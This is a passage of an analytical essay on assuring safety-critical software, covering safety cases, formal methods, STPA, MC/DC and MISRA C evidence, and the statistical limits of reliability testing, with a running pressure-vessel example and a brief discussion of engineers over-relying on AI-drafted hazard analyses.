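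Process evidence comes below this level of the argument, as a reason to trust the tests. Before relying on the black-box tests, a reader would want to know whether the testers were independent of the designers, covered every safety requirement, and ran the tests on the final code. The more the argument depends on a test, the more rigorous the process behind it has to be. Applying a SIL 2 column to the whole program would instead require the same rigour throughout.

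The gap narrows but does not close. Habli and colleagues cannot calculate how reliable each interlock must be on its own, and they accept that a judgement of assurance will always be subjective. They argue that standards depend on subjective judgement too, and that a judgement is easier to examine once it is written down. For the vessel, the argument would have to include the claim that "pressure never rises faster than 3 bar per second", which a process engineer could check against plant records.

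### Using formal methods without understanding the program

IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for the most critical software. In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Peter Ladkin asks what would count as following that recommendation. Most people would say that experienced engineers have used formal methods if they write the requirements and design in formal logic and use a theorem prover to show that the design meets the requirements. It is less clear whether a summer intern who does the same task to learn the tool and earn course credit has also used them. A third case is a team that draws its design in UML, a diagram notation without a single precise meaning, and uses a commercial tool to turn the diagrams into code. The team may also qualify, since the tool translates mechanically, but it may not have what Ladkin calls "a good intellectual handle" on what the program will do.

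All three could tick the same row of the table. Even the experienced engineer's proof covers only the step from requirements to design. The requirements may omit a critical situation, someone may change the design after the proof, or the compiler may produce code that behaves slightly differently. At the vessel, the engineer could correctly prove that the program keeps the last good value for every reading above the range.

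Ladkin would make standards more demanding rather than abolish them. He and a group of other senior software engineers list 26 specific tasks for which mature mathematical methods exist, so that an assessor can ask whether the developer did each one. He would also require a rigorous demonstration at every step from the safety requirements down to the bytes on the processor, which amounts to product evidence.

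One of Ladkin's proposals would probably have caught the vessel's flaw. He wants developers to check requirements for "relative completeness", meaning that the requirements rule out all the dangerous behaviour that can be described in their own vocabulary. The vessel's vocabulary includes readings, the sensor's range and the valve, so the developers would have to decide what the valve does when a reading is above the range. But if the vocabulary includes readings and not the true pressure, the check will miss the case in which the sensor is stuck at 8 bar while the pressure climbs, and it takes someone who knows about sensors to notice the omission.

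### Explicit claims, evidence and expertise

The National Research Council committee combined these concerns into an alternative to certification based mainly on process and testing. It asks for three things, the first of which is explicit claims: the developer must state which properties the system has, what it assumes about its surroundings and, preferably in numbers, how dependable each property is. The committee separates requirements, which concern the physical world, from specifications, which concern the signals at the software's boundary. For the vessel, the requirement is that the pressure stays below 16 bar, and the specification is that the valve closes when the reading is above 10 bar. Meeting the specification is enough to meet the requirement only if the reading follows the pressure. The designers of the A320 that overran at Warsaw made a similar assumption, that an aircraft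 without weight on both main landing gears is in the air.

The claims then need evidence, arranged in what the report calls a dependability case (elsewhere called a safety case when the property is safety). Tests count as evidence only so far as the developer can explain how they bear on a claimed property. The report calls a rigorous process essential, for instance to show that the delivered version is the one tested, but "not per se evidence of dependability". It also expects developers to revisit the case once the system is in service. If the case is based on ten demands a year on a protection system and the plant produces far more, the operator should take the system out of service or add other protection until someone has reworked the argument.

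The third element is expertise, because developers who are free to choose their own methods have to choose well. The committee acknowledged that the necessary skills were scarce. It thought that strong evidence could usually be obtained at reasonable cost only for small components, so designers should confine each critical property to a small part of the system. It also thought that some systems would be impossible to build to the required standard.

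The committee complains of a pervasive lack of data on how well development methods work, but its own method shares this weakness with the standards it criticises. It could say that elements of its approach had succeeded in critical projects for over a decade, but it had no controlled comparison to show that dependability cases produce safer systems than prescribed measures do.

### Leveson's systems analysis

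Engineers can learn how a system behaves by using Nancy Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that engineers using older methods divide a system into parts and examine how each might fail, so they miss accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. Engineers using STPA treat safety as a control problem and look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out the method in four steps.

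In the first step, analysts define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, called hazards. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* gives the example of a chemical reactor, where one loss is death from toxic exposure and the matching hazard is a release of the toxic chemical. For the vessel, the loss is death or injury from a rupture, and the hazard is pressure above 16 bar.

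In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between people and equipment. Operators are above the controller, which is above the valve, and pressure readings travel upwards. The diagram also records each controller's process model, its stored picture of what it controls. For the vessel's controller, this is a single number for the pressure.

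The third step takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list four possibilities, which for the vessel's close command might look like this:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the vessel |
|---|---|
| Missing when safety requires it | No close command while the pressure is above 10 bar |
| Given when it is dangerous | The valve closes while a pump is running, and pressure builds up in the supply pipe |
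| Given too early or too late | The pressure passes 16 bar while the valve is still closing |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The valve reopens while the pressure is still high |

In the fourth step, the analysts look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command. For example, the controller might send no close command at 12 bar because its process model still holds the value 9. That could happen if 9 was the last reading within range and the program discarded every reading after it. The analysts have found the flaw even though no component has broken, and they can add a requirement that the valve close when the controller has no valid reading.

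Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss in the same way. The unsafe command was to switch off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Its computer had recorded the craft as "landed" because vibration from the unfolding legs had triggered the touchdown sensors.

The *Handbook* says that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, so their claim needs independent confirmation. Paul Albertella, who favours STPA, cites comparisons in which it and two older methods produced broadly similar results, each with strengths and weaknesses. The method also has practical difficulties. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal version of the last step, partly because newcomers may get stuck there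 and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

STPA is also a general procedure, and a standard could list it in a table. Ladkin's summer intern could then fill in the four rows for every command without learning much about pressure vessels. STPA's advantage is that the completed STPA table contains statements about this particular vessel, which someone who knows the plant can dispute.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

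Albertella, of the British software company Codethink, applies Leveson's view to software components. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a component certified against assumptions about the car that will contain it. Albertella accepts that engineers can usefully analyse such a component but questions putting it through a full safety process. The builder of the real system must repeat or recheck the analysis, and may be tempted to skip that work if the component is already labelled safe. The vessel's transmitter could be certified and work flawlessly but still have too narrow a range for this plant.

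The company's white paper, *Safety of Software-Intensive Systems from First Principles* (Albertella and Sherwood, 2021), goes further and calls the out-of-context approach "fundamentally inapplicable" to systems with complex software. This is too strong as a general claim, since a supplier can state its assumptions and a buyer can check them. It is more persuasive for a component so large that nobody can list all the assumptions.

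Codethink has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it works for car companies that want to use Linux. If certificates for separate components are weaker evidence of safety, certified rival operating systems become less attractive and the system-level analysis that Codethink offers becomes more valuable. This interest doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound, but the company's optimism about its own alternative deserves more caution. Codethink proposes to apply STPA to the whole system, test the operating system at its boundary, and then inject faults and overload it to see whether the protections work. It presented this as work in progress that still needed a trial on a real example.

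Albertella and Sherwood also think that nobody can rigorously analyse all the behaviour of a typical modern system, which contains 10 to 100 million lines of code. This concession in their white paper is awkward for the knowledge view. They would instead specify the behaviours that matter for safety and gather statistical confidence in those. The National Research Council would rather keep the critical part small enough to understand. Both options give up on complete knowledge and require someone to decide correctly which behaviour can be left out.

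### Checking what experts know

The main objection to all these proposals is that engineers' knowledge can be biased, undocumented and hard for anyone else to check. A designer who wrongly believes the vessel fills slowly will write a test in which the pressure rises slowly, so the same error affects both the program and its test. If the designer never wrote the belief down, it is lost when the designer leaves.

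Assessments that depend on individual judgement can be inconsistent, as they have been in aviation. According to the National Research Council, one evaluator might accept a set of DO-178B records after completing a checklist, while another would find numerous deficiencies based on experience, and the standard gave no way to decide between them. In a survey it cites, 76% of respondents acknowledged that approving authorities were inconsistent. The authorities responded with more guidance and training, which made assessments more prescriptive and uniform. Defenders of prescribed measures can reasonably take this as support.

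Siddique argues in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees, the diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures, because they divide the system differently and have seen different things go wrong. And before a system enters service, nobody can verify that an analysis has found every hazard.

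The York group and the National Research Council answer that experts should have to state their knowledge in a form that others can challenge. The Council's committee suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reviewing a dependability case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to write. Stating knowledge this way works well against mistaken claims, since "pressure never rises faster than 3 bar per second" is easy to dispute. It helps much less with hazards that nobody on the project has thought of. A coverage target can help with those, because it exposes untested code whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

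### When AI drafts the analysis

Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, is concerned that engineers who start from an AI-written hazard analysis will search for hazards less widely than they would have on their own. The paper describes four mechanisms. Engineers take the draft as a guide to which kinds of hazard are relevant. Reviewers spend most of their time checking what the draft contains instead of looking for what it omits. They doubt their own findings when the AI has not listed them. Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes to produce.

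Siddique combines these mechanisms in a formula. Suppose that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI alone finds 65%. The model multiplies the engineer's ability to find a hazard that the AI missed by 0.8 for the narrower view, 0.3 for lost attention, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for lost time:

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086

The engineer now finds fewer than 9% of the hazards that the AI missed. Together they find:

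0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

That is worse than the engineer working alone. If the engineer finishes an analysis before asking the AI to look for gaps, the model gives 90%. Siddique states that the multipliers are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work, so the result is a hypothesis about how the loss could arise.

The comparison is also uneven, because the 68% figure includes a 40% cut in the engineer's time and the 90% figure includes no cut. With the same cut, working first and consulting the AI afterwards would yield only about 67%. In this model, the order of work helps only if managers leave engineers enough time.

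With these multipliers, the model predicts that starting from the AI's draft stops doing harm once the AI alone finds about 84% of the hazards. (The paper prints 74%, but its formula gives 84% with these values.) Siddique cites Charalampidou and colleagues (2024), who found that about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction. ChatGPT-4 is old by now, and a correction rate doesn't measure what share of all the hazards a system finds.

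The paper bears more clearly on the claim that compliance produces understanding as a by-product. If an AI fills in the hazard table and an engineer only edits it, the engineer may miss much of what they would have learned by doing the work. Because the finished table could look the same either way, Siddique wants assessors to ask who did each part of the analysis, in what order, and what they had already seen. These questions are about process, so assessors will still need some process evidence to judge whether engineers understand their system.

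## Whether prescribed measures find dangerous faults

Researchers have used real programs to test a few prescribed measures, including MC/DC, the coverage target for the most critical avionics software, and MISRA C, a set of coding rules that began in the car industry. The kind of faults a measure finds matters as well as the number, because most faults in a program never endanger anyone.

### How MC/DC works

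Suppose the vessel's program closes the valve whenever this decision is true:

(A and B) or C

A means that the reading is above 10 bar, B that the reading lies within the sensor's range, and C that an operator has pressed the stop button. Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | closes |
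| FTF | false | true | false | stays open |
| TFF | true | false | false | stays open |
| TFT | true | false | true | closes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, but the valve behaves differently, so A alone can change the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C.

A weaker target called decision coverage requires only that the whole decision is true at least once and false at least once. The tests TTF and FFF would satisfy it. If a programmer had typed "A or B" instead of "A and B", both tests would still pass, but FTF would fail because the valve would close at normal pressure. MC/DC is good at exposing this kind of mistake.

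The test TFF reproduces the vessel's old flaw, and it passes if the specification contains the same mistake. But the tester has to write "stays open" next to a reading above 10 bar, which at least gives someone a chance to object.

Now suppose the designers also forgot a condition D, that the signal has not changed for a minute. The valve should close then too, because the transmitter may be frozen. The correct decision would be:

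(A and B) or C or D

The program without D still passes all four tests and reaches 100% MC/DC. FTF would pass even with a transmitter frozen at 8 bar, because the expected result comes from a specification that doesn't mention frozen transmitters. Coverage would expose D if it were only in the code, and a requirements-based test would fail if D were only in the specification, but neither reveals the omission when both leave D out.

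Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run, so it does not directly reveal missing code. This is a serious limit in aviation, where almost all known software failures came from flawed requirements.

### Coverage tests against random tests

*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) compared tests built to reach a coverage target with tests chosen at random, using seven systems. Four, from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, were two parts of a cockpit display manager and two parts of a flight guidance system. The other three were a NASA model of a space shuttle docking and two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient.

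For each system, the researchers made 250 faulty copies, each with one small fault such as a wrong operator or variable. They used a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states, to generate tests that met the coverage target. They then removed redundant tests and compared each remaining set with random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median percentage of planted faults the tests revealed when the researchers checked only the program's outputs, as testers usually do. It also includes observable MC/DC, a stricter target that some of the researchers had developed.

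| System | MC/DC tests | Random tests, same size | Observable MC/DC tests | Random tests, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.1 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 | 12.1 |
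| Infusion pump alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 15.4 |

On all four Rockwell Collins systems, the MC/DC tests found fewer faults than random tests. On the first part of the cockpit display, tests built for decision coverage found 13.1% of the faults and random tests found 32.2%, a shortfall of 59.2%. That is larger than the figure given in the paper's introduction as the largest shortfall for any of the ordinary coverage targets, which is 40.6%, for decision coverage on lateral flight guidance. The worst shortfall for MC/DC was 48.2%, also on the first part of the cockpit display.

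On the other three systems, by contrast, MC/DC tests did far better than random tests, although they still missed more than half of the faults. Much of the code in these systems runs only after a particular sequence of events, which random inputs rarely produce.

The results on the avionics systems were poor, most likely because the tests triggered many faults whose wrong values never reached an output. When Gay and colleagues checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the MC/DC tests on the first part of the cockpit display found 88.6% of the faults instead of 18.6%.

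The same thing could happen at the vessel. Suppose the valve closes only if the decision is true and a separate "armed" setting is on. A test generator that leaves unneeded inputs at their default values might run all four MC/DC tests with the setting off. Coverage would be complete, but the valve would never move, and a tester watching it couldn't tell "A and B" from "A or B". Observable MC/DC prevents this by requiring each condition's effect to reach an output. It outperformed random tests on all seven systems, but it is harder to achieve. On the docking model, the generated tests met only about half of the Observable MC/DC requirements.

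### Coverage as a check on other tests

Aviation engineers are supposed to write tests from the requirements, then use coverage to see what they missed. Gay and colleagues imitated this by generating random tests and keeping only those that added coverage. On the Rockwell Collins systems, tests selected for MC/DC found between 1% and 7% more faults than random tests of the same size, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The largest gain for any coverage target was 13.1%. On the other three systems there was little or no gain, probably because the random tests reached too little of the code for the selection to help.

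These benefits are small for such a demanding target. However, random tests are a poor substitute for tests an engineer writes from requirements, so the experiment may understate or overstate what MC/DC adds in practice.

Dupuy and Leveson came closer to actual practice. Gay and colleagues report that Dupuy and Leveson used MC/DC to supplement functional tests, which check whether a program does what it is meant to do, and found that it improved the tests. They did not compare the result with random tests, so some of the improvement may have come from having more tests. That might not matter to a regulator, because a rule that makes developers write more useful tests still does some good, but it matters more to a team with a fixed testing budget.

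The two studies are compatible if MC/DC works better for checking tests than for generating them. If so, automatic test generation could make the measure less useful. Gay and colleagues think some teams will inevitably generate tests directly from the code to save money, and that in practice only the tester's honesty prevents this. Such a team would report the same coverage figure as one that wrote its tests from the requirements.

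The infusion pump also came with ten real faults that its developers later corrected. Most were omissions. The pump could start with an empty drug reservoir. If someone stopped the infusion during a dose the patient had requested, the program skipped the lockout period, and the patient could request another dose immediately after the restart. The alarm program missed any alarm condition that arose during its first step. These faults look much more dangerous than a typical wrong operator in the code.

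On the pump's manager, 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. This 93.4% shortfall is in failing tests, not faults found, and one failing test is enough to start an investigation. On the alarm program, more than 90% of the tests of each kind failed. Gay and colleagues also had corrected versions of both programs to show that a result was wrong, which a team whose specification contains the same omission would not have.

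### The C-130J dispute

DO-178B, the avionics standard that preceded DO-178C, required MC/DC at level A but not at level B, so comparing software at the two levels might show what the extra work achieves. Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported such a comparison in CrossTalk (2003), an American military software journal. It was based on static analysis, which means examining code without running it. German wrote that the analysis had revealed no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels, and concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves problems that static analysis can find.

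The software was for the C-130J transport aircraft, and Dewi Daniels had led one of the teams that analysed it. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019) argued that the data could not support German's claims about DO-178B. Most of the code had not yet been through the standard's verification process when the teams examined it in about 1996. The teams also recorded seven categories of anomaly, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents.

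The timing of the analysis is the more serious objection. Levels A and B differ mainly in how thoroughly developers verify the software. If most of the code was still unverified, the analysts compared it before developers had done the extra verification, and so had little reason to expect a difference.

Counting every anomaly equally would hide safety improvements even in finished code. According to CrossTalk, only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. Suppose level B software contains 1,000 anomalies, 10 of them dangerous, and level A work removes 9 of those 10 and nothing else. The total would fall only to 991, so an analyst comparing totals would see no significant difference, although the software had become much safer.

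Daniels's account is also weak, because it relies on one participant's memory of work done more than 20 years earlier, and Daniels had quoted German's result in 2014 without objecting to it. In a follow-up message, *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) accepted that some of the software might have been fully verified. But German's article gives no anomaly rate for either level, so readers cannot check the comparison. Martyn Thomas, an editor of the National Research Council's report on dependable software, wrote in the same discussion that the article had misled him. The A and B result is too weak to count for or against MC/DC.

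The differences between programming languages have withstood scrutiny better. C programs averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, depending on the program, while Ada programs averaged 25. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for analysis, had 4. Daniels agrees that the data show this order, and that automatically generated code had fewer defects than handwritten code. However, specialists from the company Praxis had worked on the only SPARK program, so their skill may explain some of its low rate. Even so, the data give some support to IEC 61508's advice on choosing a language.

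Daniels also describes a case in which certification did stop bad software. The worst C program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, its design did not match its requirements, and its code did not match its design. The supplier had never written safety-critical software and had given the work to a single contractor. A designated engineering representative rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement.

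### Do violations of coding rules predict faults?

C is widely used in embedded systems, although it lets programmers write error-prone code in many ways. In the IEC 61508 language table that exida reproduces, plain C is recommended at SIL 1 and not recommended at SIL 3 or 4. C is highly recommended at all four levels when it is limited to a subset and used with a coding standard and static analysis tools. Following MISRA C, the best-known subset, therefore counts substantially towards compliance with the standard.

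If the rules prevent faults, lines that break them should contain more faults than other lines. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested this on software from the chip maker NXP that let phones receive television. The developers had not used a coding standard, so the violations remained in the code. Boogerd and Moonen ran a checker for the 2004 edition of MISRA C over 214 versions of the program and looked at whether the developers later changed or deleted each offending line to fix a fault.

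About 17% of all lines were part of such a fix, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time. The checker found violations of 72 of the 141 rules. For 29 of those 72, no violation was on a faulty line, and only 9 rules predicted faulty lines significantly better than guessing. Boogerd and Moonen also sorted the rules into three groups by how violations and faults rose and fell together over time. In the best group, only 7% of violations were on faulty lines.

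The result for the nine successful rules is weaker than it sounds, because four of them had only two violations each, one of which was on a faulty line. If two lines were picked at random, at least one would be faulty 31% of the time.

Boogerd and Moonen warn that following the whole standard might have made this program less reliable. Any change to a program can introduce a new fault, and they cite an older estimate by Adams that 15% of corrections do so. If 4% of a rule's violations marked real faults, a team that repaired 100 violations would remove 4 faults and add about 15. By this reckoning, following 61 of the 72 rules would add more faults than it removed.

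That calculation probably overstates the danger. Adams's figure is for fault corrections, which may be riskier than the small edits needed to satisfy a coding rule. The calculation is also for a team cleaning up existing code, and a team that follows the rules from the start has far fewer violations to repair. But companies do apply coding standards to old code, sometimes because a customer asks for compliance, and for them the warning is reasonable.

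In *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, Boogerd and Moonen (2009) used a larger and more mature piece of NXP television software for their second study. Nearly a third of its lines broke some rule, and a single rule accounted for 83% of the violations. Ten of 88 rules predicted where faults were. Boogerd and Moonen say that only one of these had also done so in the first study, though their tables seem to show two. Even within one company, the rules that predicted faults were mostly different on the next project.

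Three of the ten rules concern conversions between types of number. A software architect on the project had already linked these conversions to known faults, which the team was correcting. The architect considered violations of the other successful rules less harmful. Boogerd and Moonen suggest starting a long project with a few rules that suit its domain and adding others once they are shown to predict faults. This would keep the coding standard but require the team to know which mistakes its software tends to contain.

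Neither study concerned a safety system, and both counted only faults that developers had found and fixed. A rule against a mistake that causes trouble once in a million hours would score zero in these studies, yet it could be worth having for a car's brake software. Coding rules also serve to keep code simple enough for analysis tools to handle. The standard has changed since the studies, so their figures for individual rules may no longer apply. The 2023 edition has 221 rules, according to Klocwork's *MISRA C:2023 enforcement*.

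### Evidence about whole standards

Studies of single measures can miss the benefits of combining them, as with MC/DC and requirements-based tests. But there is even less evidence about complete standards. In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson say they think that if respected experts were asked how much confidence to place in software because it meets a particular standard, some would answer "None at all" and others "Beyond a reasonable doubt", whichever standard it was.

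One obstacle is that nobody has agreed on what it means for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway point out that the promise in ISO 26262 of guidance to "help avoid" risk is too vague to test. They also distinguish correctness from safety, because code can match its requirements while the aircraft remains unsafe. A researcher would have to decide whether to measure correctness or safety.

The researcher would also have to decide what to examine. The text of a standard is easy to obtain, but companies may interpret it in different ways. Their practice is more relevant, but they rarely release their records. A third option is to study a particular combination of methods that a company might use to comply, such as SPARK code with MC/DC testing. The results would apply wherever engineers used that combination, but they would leave out any effect of the assessor, such as developers working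 more carefully because they know an outsider will check.

Fusani and Lami (2014), who assess companies' development processes at a research institute in Pisa, report in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* that they have seen engineers write documents after the work was done, "to show to inspectors". They also found that managers often valued conformance for its commercial benefit and not as a way to control the project. If this is common, a study comparing compliant projects with others would count teams that had only written about the measures as compliant, along with teams that had carried them out.

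Fusani and Lami also found that assessors had their own ways of interpreting conformance. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, had argued that assessors should be able to determine compliance objectively, but by this account assessors still could not. Confidentiality agreements prevented Fusani and Lami from naming the companies or saying how many had behaved this way. Only one of their six examples, a European train project, involved the failure of something declared conformant, and the loss they report is financial.

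Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, surveyed 124 safety practitioners online and concluded that safety decisions rest mainly on expert opinion and memory of earlier projects. This fits the view that standards need knowledgeable people to apply them, but it doesn't show that compliance makes engineers complacent. The survey recorded what practitioners believe influences their decisions, which may differ from what actually does.

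### What a decisive study would need

Counting failures in service is unlikely to show whether prescribed measures find dangerous faults. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, observes that developers of safety-critical software expect no failures in operation and expect their final checks to reveal no faults. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a better standard from a worse one by counting either.

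Suppose, for illustration, that one in five systems built without a standard enters service with a dangerous fault, and that compliance reduces this to one in ten. Researchers would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need a way to find dangerous faults that the developers, testers and assessors had all missed.

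Researchers could make the task easier by planting known faults. They could hide perhaps 40 dangerous faults in a system and give it to a number of professional teams. Some faults would be in the code and others in the specification, such as a missing rule for frozen transmitters or a wrong assumption about how fast the vessel fills. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would carry out the measures that a standard prescribes. The rest would have the same number of hours to study the system in whatever way they thought best. Without equal hours, one approach might find more faults only because it involved more work. Gay and colleagues used test sets of equal size for the same reason.

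The experiment Daniels proposed, in which two teams would verify open-source software to different DO-178B levels, would be cheaper but less informative. With only one team in each group, a difference in skill could be mistaken for an effect of the level. The team working its way up from level C to level A would also know the program better at each stage, so faults it found through familiarity might be credited to the higher levels. Ordinary open-source software also comes without the safety requirements of a particular aircraft, so the experiment could reveal little about mistakes in those requirements.

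Even the planted-fault study would be hard to organise. Graydon and Holloway note that students are easy to recruit but may not work as professionals do, and that professionals have little time to volunteer. They suggest that companies lend staff to experiments, much as they already let employees review technical papers, and that a trusted broker collect and anonymise companies' defect records. Researchers might also plant only the kinds of fault that occur to them, and the worst faults may be ones that nobody thinks of. They could reduce that risk by copying faults from accident and incident reports, since each of those faults has already got past a real team.

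## How much testing and field experience can establish

Without a study of that kind, a regulator could ask for direct evidence that the system is safe instead of asking what prescribed measures achieve. The builder would run the finished system many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. Whether this can work depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

### The number of tests

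Suppose a system fails on any one demand with probability *p*, and no demand influences the next. It then gets through *n* demands without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants a run so long that a system this bad would survive it only one time in a hundred:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.01

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

*n* = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 4.6 ÷ *p*

After *n* tests without a failure, engineers have 99% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*. For the vessel's shut-off, *p* is 0.002 and *n* is about 2,300. If each test takes ten minutes, including raising the pressure, watching the valve and resetting the rig, the series takes 16 days. Reaching 95% confidence takes only about 1,500 tests.

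The shut-off has to be much more reliable than its target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 1,000 demands, half the permitted rate, has only a 10% chance of getting through all 2,300 tests without failing, compared with 79% for one that fails once in 10,000.

The target of 0.002 also covers the whole shut-off, and the calculated hardware failures take up 0.00197 of it, which leaves about 0.00003 for the program. Testing the program to that figure would take some 160,000 tests. A computer that feeds simulated pressure readings to the controller, at ten seconds a test, could finish them in under three weeks. If technicians checked the hardware twice a year instead of once, the hardware's share would halve, and about 4,500 tests would be enough. IEC 61508 doesn't require such tests. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*,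 point out that a SIL implies a reliability figure for the software, but developers never have to demonstrate it. They know of very few projects that have done so adequately, and think such demonstrations should be routine. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reasons that standards probably leave out this kind of test because it isn't practical for every system. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk on a system where testing is practical, such as the vessel's shut-off.

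The same formula works for a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of demands. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour would take 4.6 billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 500,000 years on one computer.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula holds only if the tests resemble real demands, each test is independent, somebody notices every failure, and nobody changes the system.

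The vessel's flawed program shows why the mix of tests matters. Suppose pressure rises at 2.5 bar per second in one overpressure event out of 100 and slowly in the rest. The program fails on a fifth of the fast events, so it fails on 0.2% of all demands. A series of 2,300 tests with the same mix would have a 99% chance of exposing the flaw. If every test used a slow rise, the series would never expose the flaw, but the formula would still give 99% confidence. The number of tests therefore means little unless the tester knows how often fast rises occur.

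Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the operating record, not just a similar one. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. The supplier's records leave this mode out because it isn't normal operation. If the combination occasionally occurs at a new customer's site, the software will fail there despite a perfect history.

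They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working. A long record of operation in places without jamming would not have revealed this dependence.

Independence can fail if a program keeps state from one demand to the next. Suppose the vessel's controller contains a counter that overflows after 50 days of running. A rig that restarts the controller before each test will never trigger the overflow, however many tests it runs.

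Noticing every failure is also hard. A tester who checks the valve's position against a mistaken specification will record a pass even if the pressure in the vessel goes above 16 bar. Statistical tests can therefore catch a mistaken requirement only when the tester judges the result by what happens to the vessel.

### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long laboratory testing would take to produce one failure in a system that just met aviation's requirement. That requirement allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. The average wait would be 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

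A popular shortcut is to plot how the failure rate falls as developers correct each fault, then extend the line into the future. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

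The wait grows because common faults appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failures, so the count of failure-free time more or less starts again.

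Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would cut the average wait for a failure from 1.1 million years to 16 days. They considered the exception irrelevant to flight control, where a computer handles ten or more inputs a second. The vessel's shut-off nearly fits the exception because it faces a real demand about once in ten years.

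### What earlier evidence can add

People always know something about a system before they test it. For example, its developers may have a good record, or there may be a proof that the design meets its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with new observations, to work out how much this knowledge helps.

An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for *t*₀ hours without failing should expect it to run for another *t* hours with probability:

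*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Rushby's even odds for the A320 fleet follow from this rule. By the same rule, 99% confidence that the next ten years will be free of failure requires 990 years without one. In the simplest version of their model, prior belief acts like extra hours added to *t*₀. Suppose an engineer wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. The prior belief must then be worth the other 999,000 hours, so the test contributes almost nothing.

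A developer's track record is too short to justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it a chance of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) of succeeding on the next. After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new project is just like the old ones. A proof can contain errors, and it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

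Having two teams build the software separately helps less than one might expect, because some inputs are difficult for every team. If two programs for the vessel each fail on 0.002 of demands, and fail independently, both fail on 4 demands in a million. Suppose instead that each program fails only when the pressure rises fast, which happens on one demand in 100, and that each then has an independent one-in-five chance of failing. Each still fails on 0.002 of demands overall, but both now fail on 400 demands in a million, 100 times as many.

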